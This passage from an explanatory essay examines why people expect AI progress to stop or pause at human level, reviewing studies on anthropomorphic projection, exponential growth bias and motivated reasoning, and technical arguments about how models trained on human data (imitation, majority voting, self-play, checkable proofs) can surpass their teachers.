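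The assumption is also often right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that human ratings of difficulty predict quite well which questions language models get right. The same work found that people make poor use of this when they try to spot a model's errors. Dreyfuss and Raux used a 2023 model and chose a set of tasks where difficulty for humans happened not to predict the model's success. A current model would presumably answer nearly all of their questions correctly, so repeating the experiment would require much harder ones.

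There is more reason to call projection a mistake when people keep projecting after seeing how a system behaves. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI lacks some of the abilities that underlie human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and that this leaves our intuitions about how its behaviour carries over between tasks "dramatically off the mark". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments can also be misled, because humanlike answers on one task can lead them to expect humanlike answers on related ones.

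### Bias in how researchers test machines

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways in which a human standard can make researchers underrate machines. Both depend on the difference between performance, how well a system does on a test, and competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. For example, a nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows well.

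The first bias, called "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, one team found that people handled the grammar of sentences with nested clauses better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

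Sometimes a machine does badly on a test because it is weak in a skill that people barely notice using. Language models did well on puzzles about how one string of letters relates to another, but worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models were bad at. Millière and Rathkopf use the case to show that a task that looks trivial to people may not be trivial for a machine.

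The other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a machine can't really have an ability if it works differently from a person. A program with a general method of addition can add even if no human adds that way, while one that looks up sums in an enormous table can't, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table.

This second bias could protect the ceiling belief from almost any evidence. Someone who dismisses every unhumanlike success as a trick will never have to admit that a machine has reached human level, let alone passed it. Auxiliary oversight has a milder effect because it makes AI look less capable than it is only until somebody designs a better test.

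Researchers can also set the human standard too high. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. A critic might demand near-perfect grammar from a model before granting that it knows the rules, while excusing the slips people make all the time.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they say a machine can have an ability without having the human version of it.

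### When anthropomorphism makes people expect too much

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that comparing machines with people has mostly made us too optimistic. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, starts with the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020, and describes four fallacies behind such predictions:

1. Progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted his brother's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon.
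2. What is easy for us is easy for machines, and what is hard for us is hard for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.
3. Human words for what machines do, such as "read" and "understand", describe them accurately. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned shortcuts that work only on that test.
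4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer could have it without a body.

The second fallacy is the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux measured four years later. Their results fit both Mitchell's account and the opposite one. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions, and their expectations rose more after it succeeded at something hard than at something easy. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which Mitchell blamed humanlike descriptions of AI for people "over attributing" abilities to it.

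Some of the examples in her paper no longer hold. She listed holding a conversation among the hardest things for machines, but ChatGPT could do it when it came out the following year. Still, she was right that difficulty for humans is a poor guide to the order in which machines learn things, as the mathematics results and the miscounted mugs both show.

Mitchell's discussion of the fourth fallacy leads her to question whether a machine could be superintelligent while lacking basic common sense. She argues that intelligence in people is closely bound up with emotions, desires and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that "pure rationality" could exist without them. She too is inferring what machines can do from the human pattern of ability, and here the inference lowers expectations. Evidence that these traits go together in people does not show that they must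 go together in a machine. AI's recent record in mathematics suggests that a machine can have at least some abilities without others that accompany them in people.

Anthropomorphism can raise or lower expectations of AI, so anyone who uses it to explain a mistaken forecast should say in advance which effect they expect. The experiments suggest that expectations rise after people see a machine do something they find hard, and fall after they see it fail at something easy. They also suggest that people expect too much of machines on easy tasks and too little on hard ones. Someone who follows news about AI in mathematics would therefore probably be more optimistic than someone who mostly notices a chatbot's silly mistakes, even if they anthropomorphise equally.

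The same person can also underestimate AI at first and overestimate it later. In an extension of their theory, Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that assumes the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI that keeps improving. The firm adopts the AI too late, and then uses it even for tasks that people still do better.

### From present systems to an endpoint

All of these experiments test predictions about existing AI systems, not about how good AI will eventually become, so none of them tests the ceiling belief or the pause belief.

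Projection doesn't imply a ceiling either. Dreyfuss and Raux's model allows a machine to have more ability than any person, and at every level of difficulty their participants thought ChatGPT was more likely to succeed than a random person. Someone who fully projected the human pattern of ability onto AI could still expect superintelligence, but would expect AI to count mugs reliably before it proved famous theorems. While AI still miscounted mugs, this person would think that human level was far away, not that AI would stop there.

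Imagining AI as a person might lead to a ceiling more directly. A child's abilities level off in adulthood, and people may expect a machine's to do the same. Researchers could test this by describing an AI that has gone from beginner to professional at some task. Half the participants would see it described as Morgan, and the rest as a black box. Everyone would then draw how its ability will change over the next ten years, on a scale that extends well past the best human. If the lines for Morgan flattened near human level more often, that would support the explanation. But they might not, since people in the adoption experiment were more willing to give Morgan all the work.

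## Underestimating growth and wanting humans to stay ahead

People may also underestimate AI for reasons that don't depend on imagining it as a person. They may misjudge how fast a steadily growing quantity increases, or they may dislike the idea of machines overtaking us and so find it less believable. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation in business, tested both explanations in six studies, which seem to be the most direct experiments on either one.

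### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by a constant percentage in each period. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large such a quantity will become. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to continue series of numbers, such as an index of pollution.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give a typical series. An index stands at 3 in 1971, then at 7, 20 and 55, and at 148 in 1975. Each value is about 2.72 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 comes from multiplying by 2.72 five more times:

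148.4 × 2.718^5 ≈ 22,026

Intuitive guesses are far lower. According to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a simple formula describes the guesses in the 1975 experiments. If the quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue the series as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In the example, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the imagined factor is about 1.22, and five years of that turn 148 into only about 400. Someone who guesses this way has understood that the index multiplies, but is using a growth rate of 22% a year when the real one is 172%.

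People judge the same numbers much more accurately when they are shown in reverse, as an index falling from 22,026 towards 3. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They were accurate with straight lines but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. People who knew more mathematics underestimated them less. A calculator helps only partly, because it corrects the arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how the growth works. Cordes and colleagues (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, also found that people greatly overestimate how accurate their own answers are.

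Underestimating growth can affect which policies people support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people thought the virus was spreading at a constant pace, and that correcting this made them more willing to support restrictions.

People who know about exponential growth bias can still get the numbers wrong. A University of Kansas release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), puts the value of a penny doubled 64 times at more than $184 billion. The correct value is about $184 quadrillion, a million times more.

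Computing has grown exponentially for decades. Meikle notes that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and 10 million in 2002, or about 61% more each year. He also imagines a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver. Anyone who expects equal gains every year will think the car has a long way to go, but if its ability keeps tripling, it will reach human level at the next step.

Underestimating growth could explain why people are surprised when a machine catches up with us, but not why they would expect it to stop there. Human level has no special place in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula. Someone with the bias will expect AI to reach human level later than it will, and then to move ahead of us more slowly than it will. That may look like a belief in a pause, but it doesn't involve believing that anything holds AI back.

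### What people thought computers could do in 2017

For Study 1, Meikle recruited 213 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In September 2017 they estimated when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first become able to. They could also answer "never". By Meikle's reckoning, machines had already done four of the tasks:

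| Task | Year a machine did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants placed each of these in the future. Machines could arguably do four more tasks by then, such as translating, or writing news articles that 100 random people couldn't tell from human ones. The median answer was 2025 for translation and 2030 for the rest, and between 15% and 30% said "never". Most participants thought no machine would ever write a blockbuster screenplay (52%) or found a religion (73%).

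The study shows that many people's knowledge of AI was out of date, but it doesn't show that they had misjudged a growth rate. The program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals only that year, and a person who missed the news would naturally guess that AI was still a few years from doing so. The cancer task is also a doubtful example. The main result Meikle describes is that IBM's Watson system suggested the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, and choosing a treatment is different from identifying the disease.

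Study 2 compared 388 online participants with the experts Müller and Bostrom had surveyed about HLMI and those Baum and his colleagues had asked about the Turing test. Meikle predicted that lay people would give later dates than the experts, but they gave the same or earlier ones. Lay people's median dates were 2040 for an even chance of HLMI and 2055 for a 90% chance, compared with 2045 and 2075 for the experts. Lay people gave a computer an even chance of passing an hour-long Turing test by 2030, and the experts gave it an even chance by 2040.

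Meikle didn't have the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the differences were due to chance. The experts also answered between 2009 and 2013, and some might have given earlier dates if asked in 2017. Both groups may have been too cautious. Still, if exponential growth bias strongly shaped what ordinary people expect of AI, they should have given later dates than the experts, who included enthusiasts from AGI conferences.

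In a small pilot study, a hundred lay people estimated when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Their median answer was 2055, later than the estimate of the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had told Meikle it would probably not happen until 2025 or 2030. Russell considered his own estimate more pessimistic than most experts' view. At the end of 2025, people were still doing most of the driving.

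Study 3 directly measured how much people underestimate compound growth. Each of 455 participants imagined a dollar in a bank account that grew at one of six rates and guessed, without calculating, how much the account would hold after 20 and 40 years. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40. At 50% a year, the figures were 98% and 100%. The correct answer for 10% growth over 20 years is $6.73, and the median error was $3.73. Someone who simply added ten cents a year would guess $3 and be off by that same amount.

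Meikle concludes that people become less accurate when growth is faster or lasts longer. He measures errors in dollars, which partly guarantees this result. If $1 grows for 20 years, someone who always guesses half the right amount is about $3 out at 10% annual growth, but more than half a million dollars out if the money doubles every year. The share of people who guess too low is better evidence, and it rises steeply between 10% and 50% growth. But people who misjudge a bank balance may not reason the same way about AI, and there is no sign in the Study 2 forecasts that they do.

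### Overtaking humans and overtaking chimpanzees

In motivated reasoning, people's wishes affect how they judge evidence. According to Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, this makes people more likely to arrive at the conclusions they want. In the University of Kansas release, Meikle gives the example of a man with a 40% chance of getting cancer who feels healthy, doesn't want to be ill, and puts his chance at 20%. Meikle thinks people do the same with AI, "sticking our head in the sand" because we want humans to be superior.

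Unlike exponential growth bias, the wish for humans to stay ahead could explain why people expect AI to stop at human level in particular, since any further progress would put AI ahead. People could accept every improvement up to that level and doubt the next one. They might also redefine what is essentially human as machines advance, so that humans still seem superior.

Meikle's Study 4 is a clever attempt to detect the motive. He randomly assigned 802 online participants to compare computers with either humans or chimpanzees. The instructions defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Participants in the human group first chose one of six statements: that humans are a hundred, a thousand or a million times more intelligent than computers, or that computers are more intelligent than humans by one of those amounts. They then chose how much more intelligent computers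 become each year: 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%.

The survey projected these two answers 50 years ahead and showed participants the result. In Meikle's example, someone has answered that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improve by 50% a year. The calculation is:

1. Computers improve by a factor of 1.5 each year, so after 50 years they have improved by a factor of 1.5^50, or about 638 million.
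2. They started 1,000 times behind, so divide by 1,000.
3. Computers end up about 638,000 times more intelligent than humans. (The survey rounded this to 600,000.)

Computers would catch up after only about 17 years, since 1.5^17 is roughly 985. The other 33 years produce the enormous lead.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. With the same starting gap, if computers improved by 1% a year, humans would still be about 600 times ahead after 50 years. At 25% a year, computers would be 70 times ahead, and at 250%, they would be ahead by a 25-digit factor.

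Finally, participants rated how much they agreed with the result, from 1 to 7. Apart from pride, people might reject it because, for example, the number looks absurd, they distrust the arithmetic, or they regret the growth rate they picked. These reasons also apply to the group asked about chimpanzees. The wording was otherwise identical, and few people mind if a computer outwits a chimpanzee, so any extra reluctance in the human group should come from not wanting to be overtaken.

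The human group did agree less, with a mean of 4.29 against 4.54 for the chimpanzee group. As Meikle had predicted, the gap was wider among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, with means of 4.31 and 4.89.

His figures also support his explanation in another way. If fast growth was equally popular in both groups, the people who chose 1% or 25% must have had almost the same mean in both groups, about 4.3. The reluctance seems to appear only at the rates that give computers the largest leads. At 1%, a person who started with humans ahead would have seen them stay ahead, and so had no unwelcome result to reject.

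But the effects are small. Whether the question was about humans or chimpanzees accounts for about 1% of the variation in the answers, or 3% among those who chose fast growth. If we picked one fast-growth participant at random from each group, the one judging chimpanzees would agree more strongly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both groups were also, on average, on the agreeing side of 4, the middle of the scale. The average participant was slightly inclined to accept that computers would overtake humans, or would be as far ahead or behind as their own answers implied.

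The chimpanzee comparison is also weaker than it looks, because participants chose their own starting points. It is easy to believe that computers are already far more intelligent than chimpanzees, and anyone who does will readily agree that computers will be ahead in 50 years. Fewer people in 2018 would have believed that computers were already far more intelligent than humans. The two groups may therefore have been judging different projections, and Meikle doesn't report which options each group chose. Participants also chose the growth rate after learning which species they were judging, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two fast-growth groups were alike. Giving everyone the same gap and the same rate would have removed both problems.

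Even then, participants may be reluctant to believe that computers will overtake humans for reasons other than wanting humans to stay ahead. They might think that the last stretch to human intelligence is especially hard, or that a machine can't outdo the people it learns from. These beliefs may be wrong, but even someone who wants computers to overtake humans could hold them.

All of the studies used Mechanical Turk, and Study 4 paid ten cents. Meikle says many participants in his online studies fail simple attention checks. But careless answers would usually hide a difference between randomly assigned groups rather than create one, so they aren't a good reason to dismiss the result. It is less clear how far the result applies to people outside the United States, or to people in 2026, who have used far more capable AI.

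### Pleasant and unpleasant futures

In Study 5, 639 participants rated four predictions, one of which was that computers would be "far more capable than humans in every way" by 2080. A control group saw only the predictions. A second group saw each prediction with a pleasant consequence, such as computers solving world hunger, and a third group saw each with an unpleasant one, such as computers governing humans. Before rating a prediction, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true.

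Mean agreement was 4.16 for the bare predictions, 4.15 with pleasant consequences and 3.66 with unpleasant ones. Meikle concludes that people reject what they find aversive. But the unpleasant versions also add a claim, and someone can believe that all cars will be self-driving by 2040 yet doubt that governments will forbid people to drive. The pleasant versions add claims too, and these didn't lower agreement, which somewhat supports Meikle's conclusion. However, people may just find it more plausible that passengers will sleep in self-driving cars than that the law will ban human drivers.

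Study 6 was an attempt to combine the two biases. The 909 participants read that computers would help with, or replace people in, a growing number of American jobs. The number rose each year by 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. Participants then rated a prediction, either that computers would eventually help with essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, or that they would replace people in essentially all jobs and bring poverty. The mean rating was 4.09 for the pleasant prediction and 3.48 for the unpleasant one.

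Again the two versions differ in more than how pleasant they are, because a computer can help with a job without being able to do it alone. The effect of the growth rate is also hard to interpret. People agreed somewhat more with the slowest growth (3.99) than with the fastest (3.63), but the slow version gave computers until the year 4516 and the fast one only until 2055, so it was reasonable to be more confident in the slow one. The 2055 date was also too late, since growth of 50% a year would have covered all the jobs by about 2038. Meikle had also predicted that unpleasant consequences would make people underestimate growth more, but found no significant evidence of this.

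Meikle and Bonner returned to the question in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), published in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. According to the University of Kansas release, their two experiments with several hundred Americans found that people resisted the unwelcome implications of a growth rate even when they had predicted it themselves. In one question, participants imagined AI that equals human intelligence in 20 years and rated how positive they felt about that future. The dissertation, by contrast, had only presumed that people would dislike being overtaken by computers.

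Wishful thinking can also make people expect too much of AI. Meikle suggests that experts may be too optimistic about the Turing test because many of them work on it. Someone who hopes AI will cure a relative's illness, or who has invested in an AI company, has a motive to believe in superhuman AI. Motivated reasoning would therefore lead people to believe that AI will stop at human level only if they want it to stop there.

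A person can also hold a comforting belief without being biased. Meikle cites a 2018 Gallup poll in which most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs, but not their own. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four in five workers would be right to expect to keep theirs.

### Whether intelligence grows by a percentage

Studies 3 and 4 treat intelligence as if it grew like a bank balance, but intelligence lacks the natural unit and zero that give "10% more" a definite meaning for money. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that minds can't be ranked on a single line applies directly to Study 4, since without such a ranking nobody can say what it would mean for a computer to be 600,000 times more intelligent than a person. Meikle acknowledges that some participants may not have thought the two kinds of intelligence comparable.

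Even with a good measure of a single skill, the same growth can correctly be described as linear or exponential. Chess engines have gained roughly 45 Elo points a year, which is linear growth. But under the Elo formula, each 45-point gain multiplies the ratio of an engine's expected score to a fixed opponent's by 10^(45/400), or about 1.3, so by that ratio the engines have improved by about 30% a year. A participant who has to choose between 25% and 50% for intelligence as a whole may therefore have no correct answer to give.

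Someone who picks 50% anyway and then disagrees with the projection may have decided that 50% was a bad guess, or that it describes the present and not the next 50 years. Giving up an assumption because it leads to an absurd conclusion is often good reasoning. This could explain why agreement was lukewarm in both groups, but not why it was lower for humans than for chimpanzees.

Real growth also tends to level off. Meikle illustrates exponential growth with a disease whose cases double every day. After 27 days it has infected less than 1% of 7.5 billion people, and a week later it has infected everyone, which would surprise most people. But on day 35 the disease would need 17 billion victims, and a real epidemic slows down long before then as it runs out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all processes of this kind face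 a limit. In the long run, they may be better described by a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches its limit. People who underestimate growth may partly be relying on experience of trends that flattened.

AI progress will probably level off somewhere, but that is no reason to expect it to level off at human level. A logistic curve rises fastest halfway to its limit. If progress on some task followed such a curve and the limit were twice human performance, AI would be improving fastest as it passed human level.

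The charge of bias is fairer when the growing quantity can be measured in a standard unit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". Its example is a dispute over forecasts by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can reliably complete. Task length is measured in hours, so it can double in a way that intelligence can't. But the article includes no experiment showing that critics of such forecasts misjudge exponential growth. They may just expect growth to slow.

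### Status quo bias, anchoring and availability

Several other biases could lead people to expect AI to stop at human level, but the evidence for them is much thinner. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current. Humans are the most capable thinkers we know of, so someone with this bias might resist the idea that this will change. But the term strictly describes preferences and choices, not predictions, and no experiment seems to have tested whether the bias affects beliefs about how capable AI can become. Study 5 is slight evidence against such an effect, because participants accepted large changes as readily when the consequences were pleasant as when there were none.

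Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number or example already in mind and adjust too little. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median guess was 25%, and when it stopped at 65, the median was 45%. Human ability is an obvious anchor for anyone estimating what a machine could do, and people who adjust too little from it would end up with an estimate close to human level.

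People seem to use themselves as an anchor when they judge each other. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, a replication of work by the psychologist Justin Kruger, describes how people start from their own skill and adjust too little for everyone else's, so they rate themselves above average at easy activities and below average at hard ones. The closest evidence for AI is Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people start from what is hard for humans when they predict which questions ChatGPT will get right, but this concerns the abilities of an existing system. Nobody seems to have tested whether people give lower estimates of AI's eventual ability after seeing a scale that ends at human level, such as the OECD's, than after seeing a longer one.

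Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It could push people's expectations of AI either way. Yudkowsky's point that we deal only with other humans in daily life is roughly an appeal to availability, and suggests that superhuman AI is hard to imagine. But films and novels have given most of us vivid examples of machines that outthink their makers, which should make it easier. There seems to be no experiment on which examples people think of when they estimate how far AI can go.

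## Whether learning from humans limits a system to human level

Someone who knows how developers train AI can expect it to stop at human level without being biased. Developers train language models on text that people wrote, and then on people's ratings of the models' answers, so it seems natural to conclude that the models can't become better than those people. A reader of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) had heard skilled Google engineers argue that even huge networks must "cap out at human-level intelligence", because that is the level of the internet.

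### The argument from imitation

In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce what people did or wrote. In training on ratings, people score its answers and it learns to give the kind they score highly. The argument goes like this:

1. Imitation rewards a system for matching people, not for doing better than they did.
2. Ratings reward only the improvements that the raters recognise.
3. A system gets better only at what its training rewards.
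4. Imitation and ratings alone will therefore not make a system better than people.

The mathematics of imitation learning supports the first premise. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

Here s_i is a situation, a_i is what the expert did in it, and π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability the system gives to that action. If a chess expert blunders, a system that predicts the blunder scores better than one that predicts the right move. The examples also don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Once the system makes a mistake, it can end up in situations that no example covers, where it makes more mistakes. Pure imitation can therefore leave a system some way below the experts it imitates.

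Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the argument in *Transcendence*. If every teacher is equally likely to have answered any question, and a model gives each answer exactly as often as the teachers do, the model's expected score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's score.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on learning by trial and error, argue for the second premise in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learns from such judgments can't discover strategies the raters don't appreciate, and that this puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. The essay *On the future of language models* concludes more generally that language models in their simplest form naturally end up near human level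 and don't go far beyond it.

But people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Most of us can pick the funniest of a hundred jokes without being able to write it, so raters can train a system to do better work than they could. The third premise is doubtful too, since a system may pick up abilities that nobody rewarded directly. The conclusion also covers only two kinds of training, and chess engines need neither.

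### Why engineers may slow down past human level

There is also a practical reason to expect progress to slow once a system reaches human level. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) lists three ways people help engineers improve a system that still performs worse than people do. They can supply correct answers for it to learn from, they can explain how they got an answer that it missed, and their error rate shows how much room it has to improve.

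In one of Ng's examples, a system diagnoses patients from X-rays. A person with a little training gets 15% of the images wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng would use the team's 2% as human level, because the lowest possible error rate is at most 2%. If the system gets 10% wrong, its engineers know that it could improve by at least 8 percentage points. If it gets 1% wrong, the team makes more mistakes than it does, and nobody knows how much better it could be.

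*Machine learning progress gets harder*, a set of notes on one of Ng's lectures, shows why this matters. Suppose a team of people gets 0.5% of cases wrong, while a system gets 0.6% wrong on the examples it learned from and 0.8% on new ones. The system is close to the team on familiar examples, so the engineers should work on how well it handles new ones. Now suppose its error rates fall to 0.3% and 0.4%. The team's 0.5% no longer helps the engineers decide what to work on, because that depends on the lowest possible error rate. If that rate is 0.3%, they should still work on new examples. If it is 0.1%, the system has more to gain on the familiar ones.

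Ng concludes, without offering measurements, that progress is usually slower once machines have surpassed people. The slowdown on ImageNet may be an example, but chess engines, which don't depend on human answers, kept improving. Ng makes an exception for systems that are better than people overall but still worse at some part of the task, such as transcribing very fast speech. People can still help with that part, and because AI's abilities are so uneven, the exception may apply for a long time.

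His reasoning supports the belief that AI will pause at human level, not that human level is a ceiling, and it applies mainly to tasks where people supply the answers. He notes that machines already predict delivery times better than people do. A system can learn to do this from actual arrival times, without relying on people's estimates.

### Averaging away mistakes

A system can get past the limit by learning from many people who make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. With eleven such teachers, the majority is right 92% of the time.

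A language model can act as a majority vote without anyone designing it to. If 70% of its teachers answer "yes", it learns to give "yes" a probability of about 70%. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the model then answers at random in those proportions, it does no better than its teachers. But lowering a setting called the temperature makes the model choose its most probable answer more often. At a temperature near zero, it nearly always gives the majority's answer.

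Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models on written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

At a temperature near zero, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500. That is a big improvement for the first, since a player rated 1500 should score roughly 95 points in 100 games against one rated 1000. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and they don't all blunder in the same way.

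The third model did no better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Presumably the stronger players have more of their mistakes in common, and a vote can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. All three models were far below the best humans, so the experiment can't show that averaging would take a system past them. The researchers say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

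Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a stronger result with invented facts. They simulated 100 teachers who each knew only 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model that learned from all of them got over 80% right. It could do this because about 20 teachers give the right answer to any one question, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

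Real people's mistakes are less scattered. If 70 out of 100 people believe the same myth, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to surpass its teachers. People write more about what they know, so a model may learn law mostly from lawyers and cryptography mostly from cryptographers. It may also combine facts from different people. If one teacher writes that an inventor was born in Bergen, and another writes that Bergen is in Norway, the model might work out that the inventor was born in Norway, even if neither teacher knew.

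### Predicting more than the writer knew

Yudkowsky replies to the engineers that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply the primes 53 and 61 and write "3233, 53, 61", but a model that has read only "3233" has to find its factors to predict the rest. Similarly, a scientist only has to report how an experiment turned out, while a model predicting the results section has to work out the result. So even a model that only predicts human text could keep getting better at prediction long after it had surpassed the writers.

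Language models are already better than people at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and even a model with less than a thousandth as many parameters beat every participant. The gap was much smaller when only whole words counted. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may win because they store more general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning.

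*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes an example from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, but he never found the laws of their motion. An AI that had to predict each entry in his journal would do better if it discovered those laws. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, use a thought experiment to argue that an AI trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have thought in terms of Newton's mechanics, and that getting beyond it would have taken experiments. The examples differ partly in their data, since Brahe's journal contains measurements that nobody had yet explained, while most writing contains explanations that people already believe.

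A model can predict well without learning the law underlying its data. According to the supplement, language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than people, but objected that how hard a task is to master reveals little about a system far from mastering it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but written in code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, yet you can win a third of your games by guessing. Christiano also thought models might do much of their useful reasoning by copying the steps people write down.

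Even a model more capable than the people it learned from might not show it. If it is trained to continue a text as a person would, it should reproduce the mistakes that person would make. Another reader imagined a model trained on human chess games that predicts Magnus Carlsen's moves superbly. Stockfish would still beat it easily, because Stockfish is designed to win games rather than predict human moves.

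### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017, learned from the rules of Go and games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to explore 1,600 lines of play, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen.
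3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

The better network then makes the next search stronger, so the program can always learn from moves better than its own first guesses. AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to 0.

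The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

A system can start from human examples and go far beyond them if it then has something else to learn from. AlphaGo Master, which used human data, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero was stronger still without human data, but that doesn't mean human examples are harmful.

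Self-play needs a fast way to play millions of games and a rule that decides who won. Go provides both, but translation has no such rule. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, fields where self-play brings large improvements are likely to be "the exception rather than the rule". *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a form of self-play in which a language model writes its own questions and then answers them. This removes the need for human questions, but something still has to score the answers, and scoring that imitates human raters will have the same limits they do.

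### Answers that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. This can work even if no human has found the proof before or understands it.

Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and in 2024 it performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which taught a model to reason by giving it "the right incentives" instead of showing it how to solve each problem. AI's breakthroughs of 2026 came in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, but that alone doesn't show how much this kind of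 training contributed to them.

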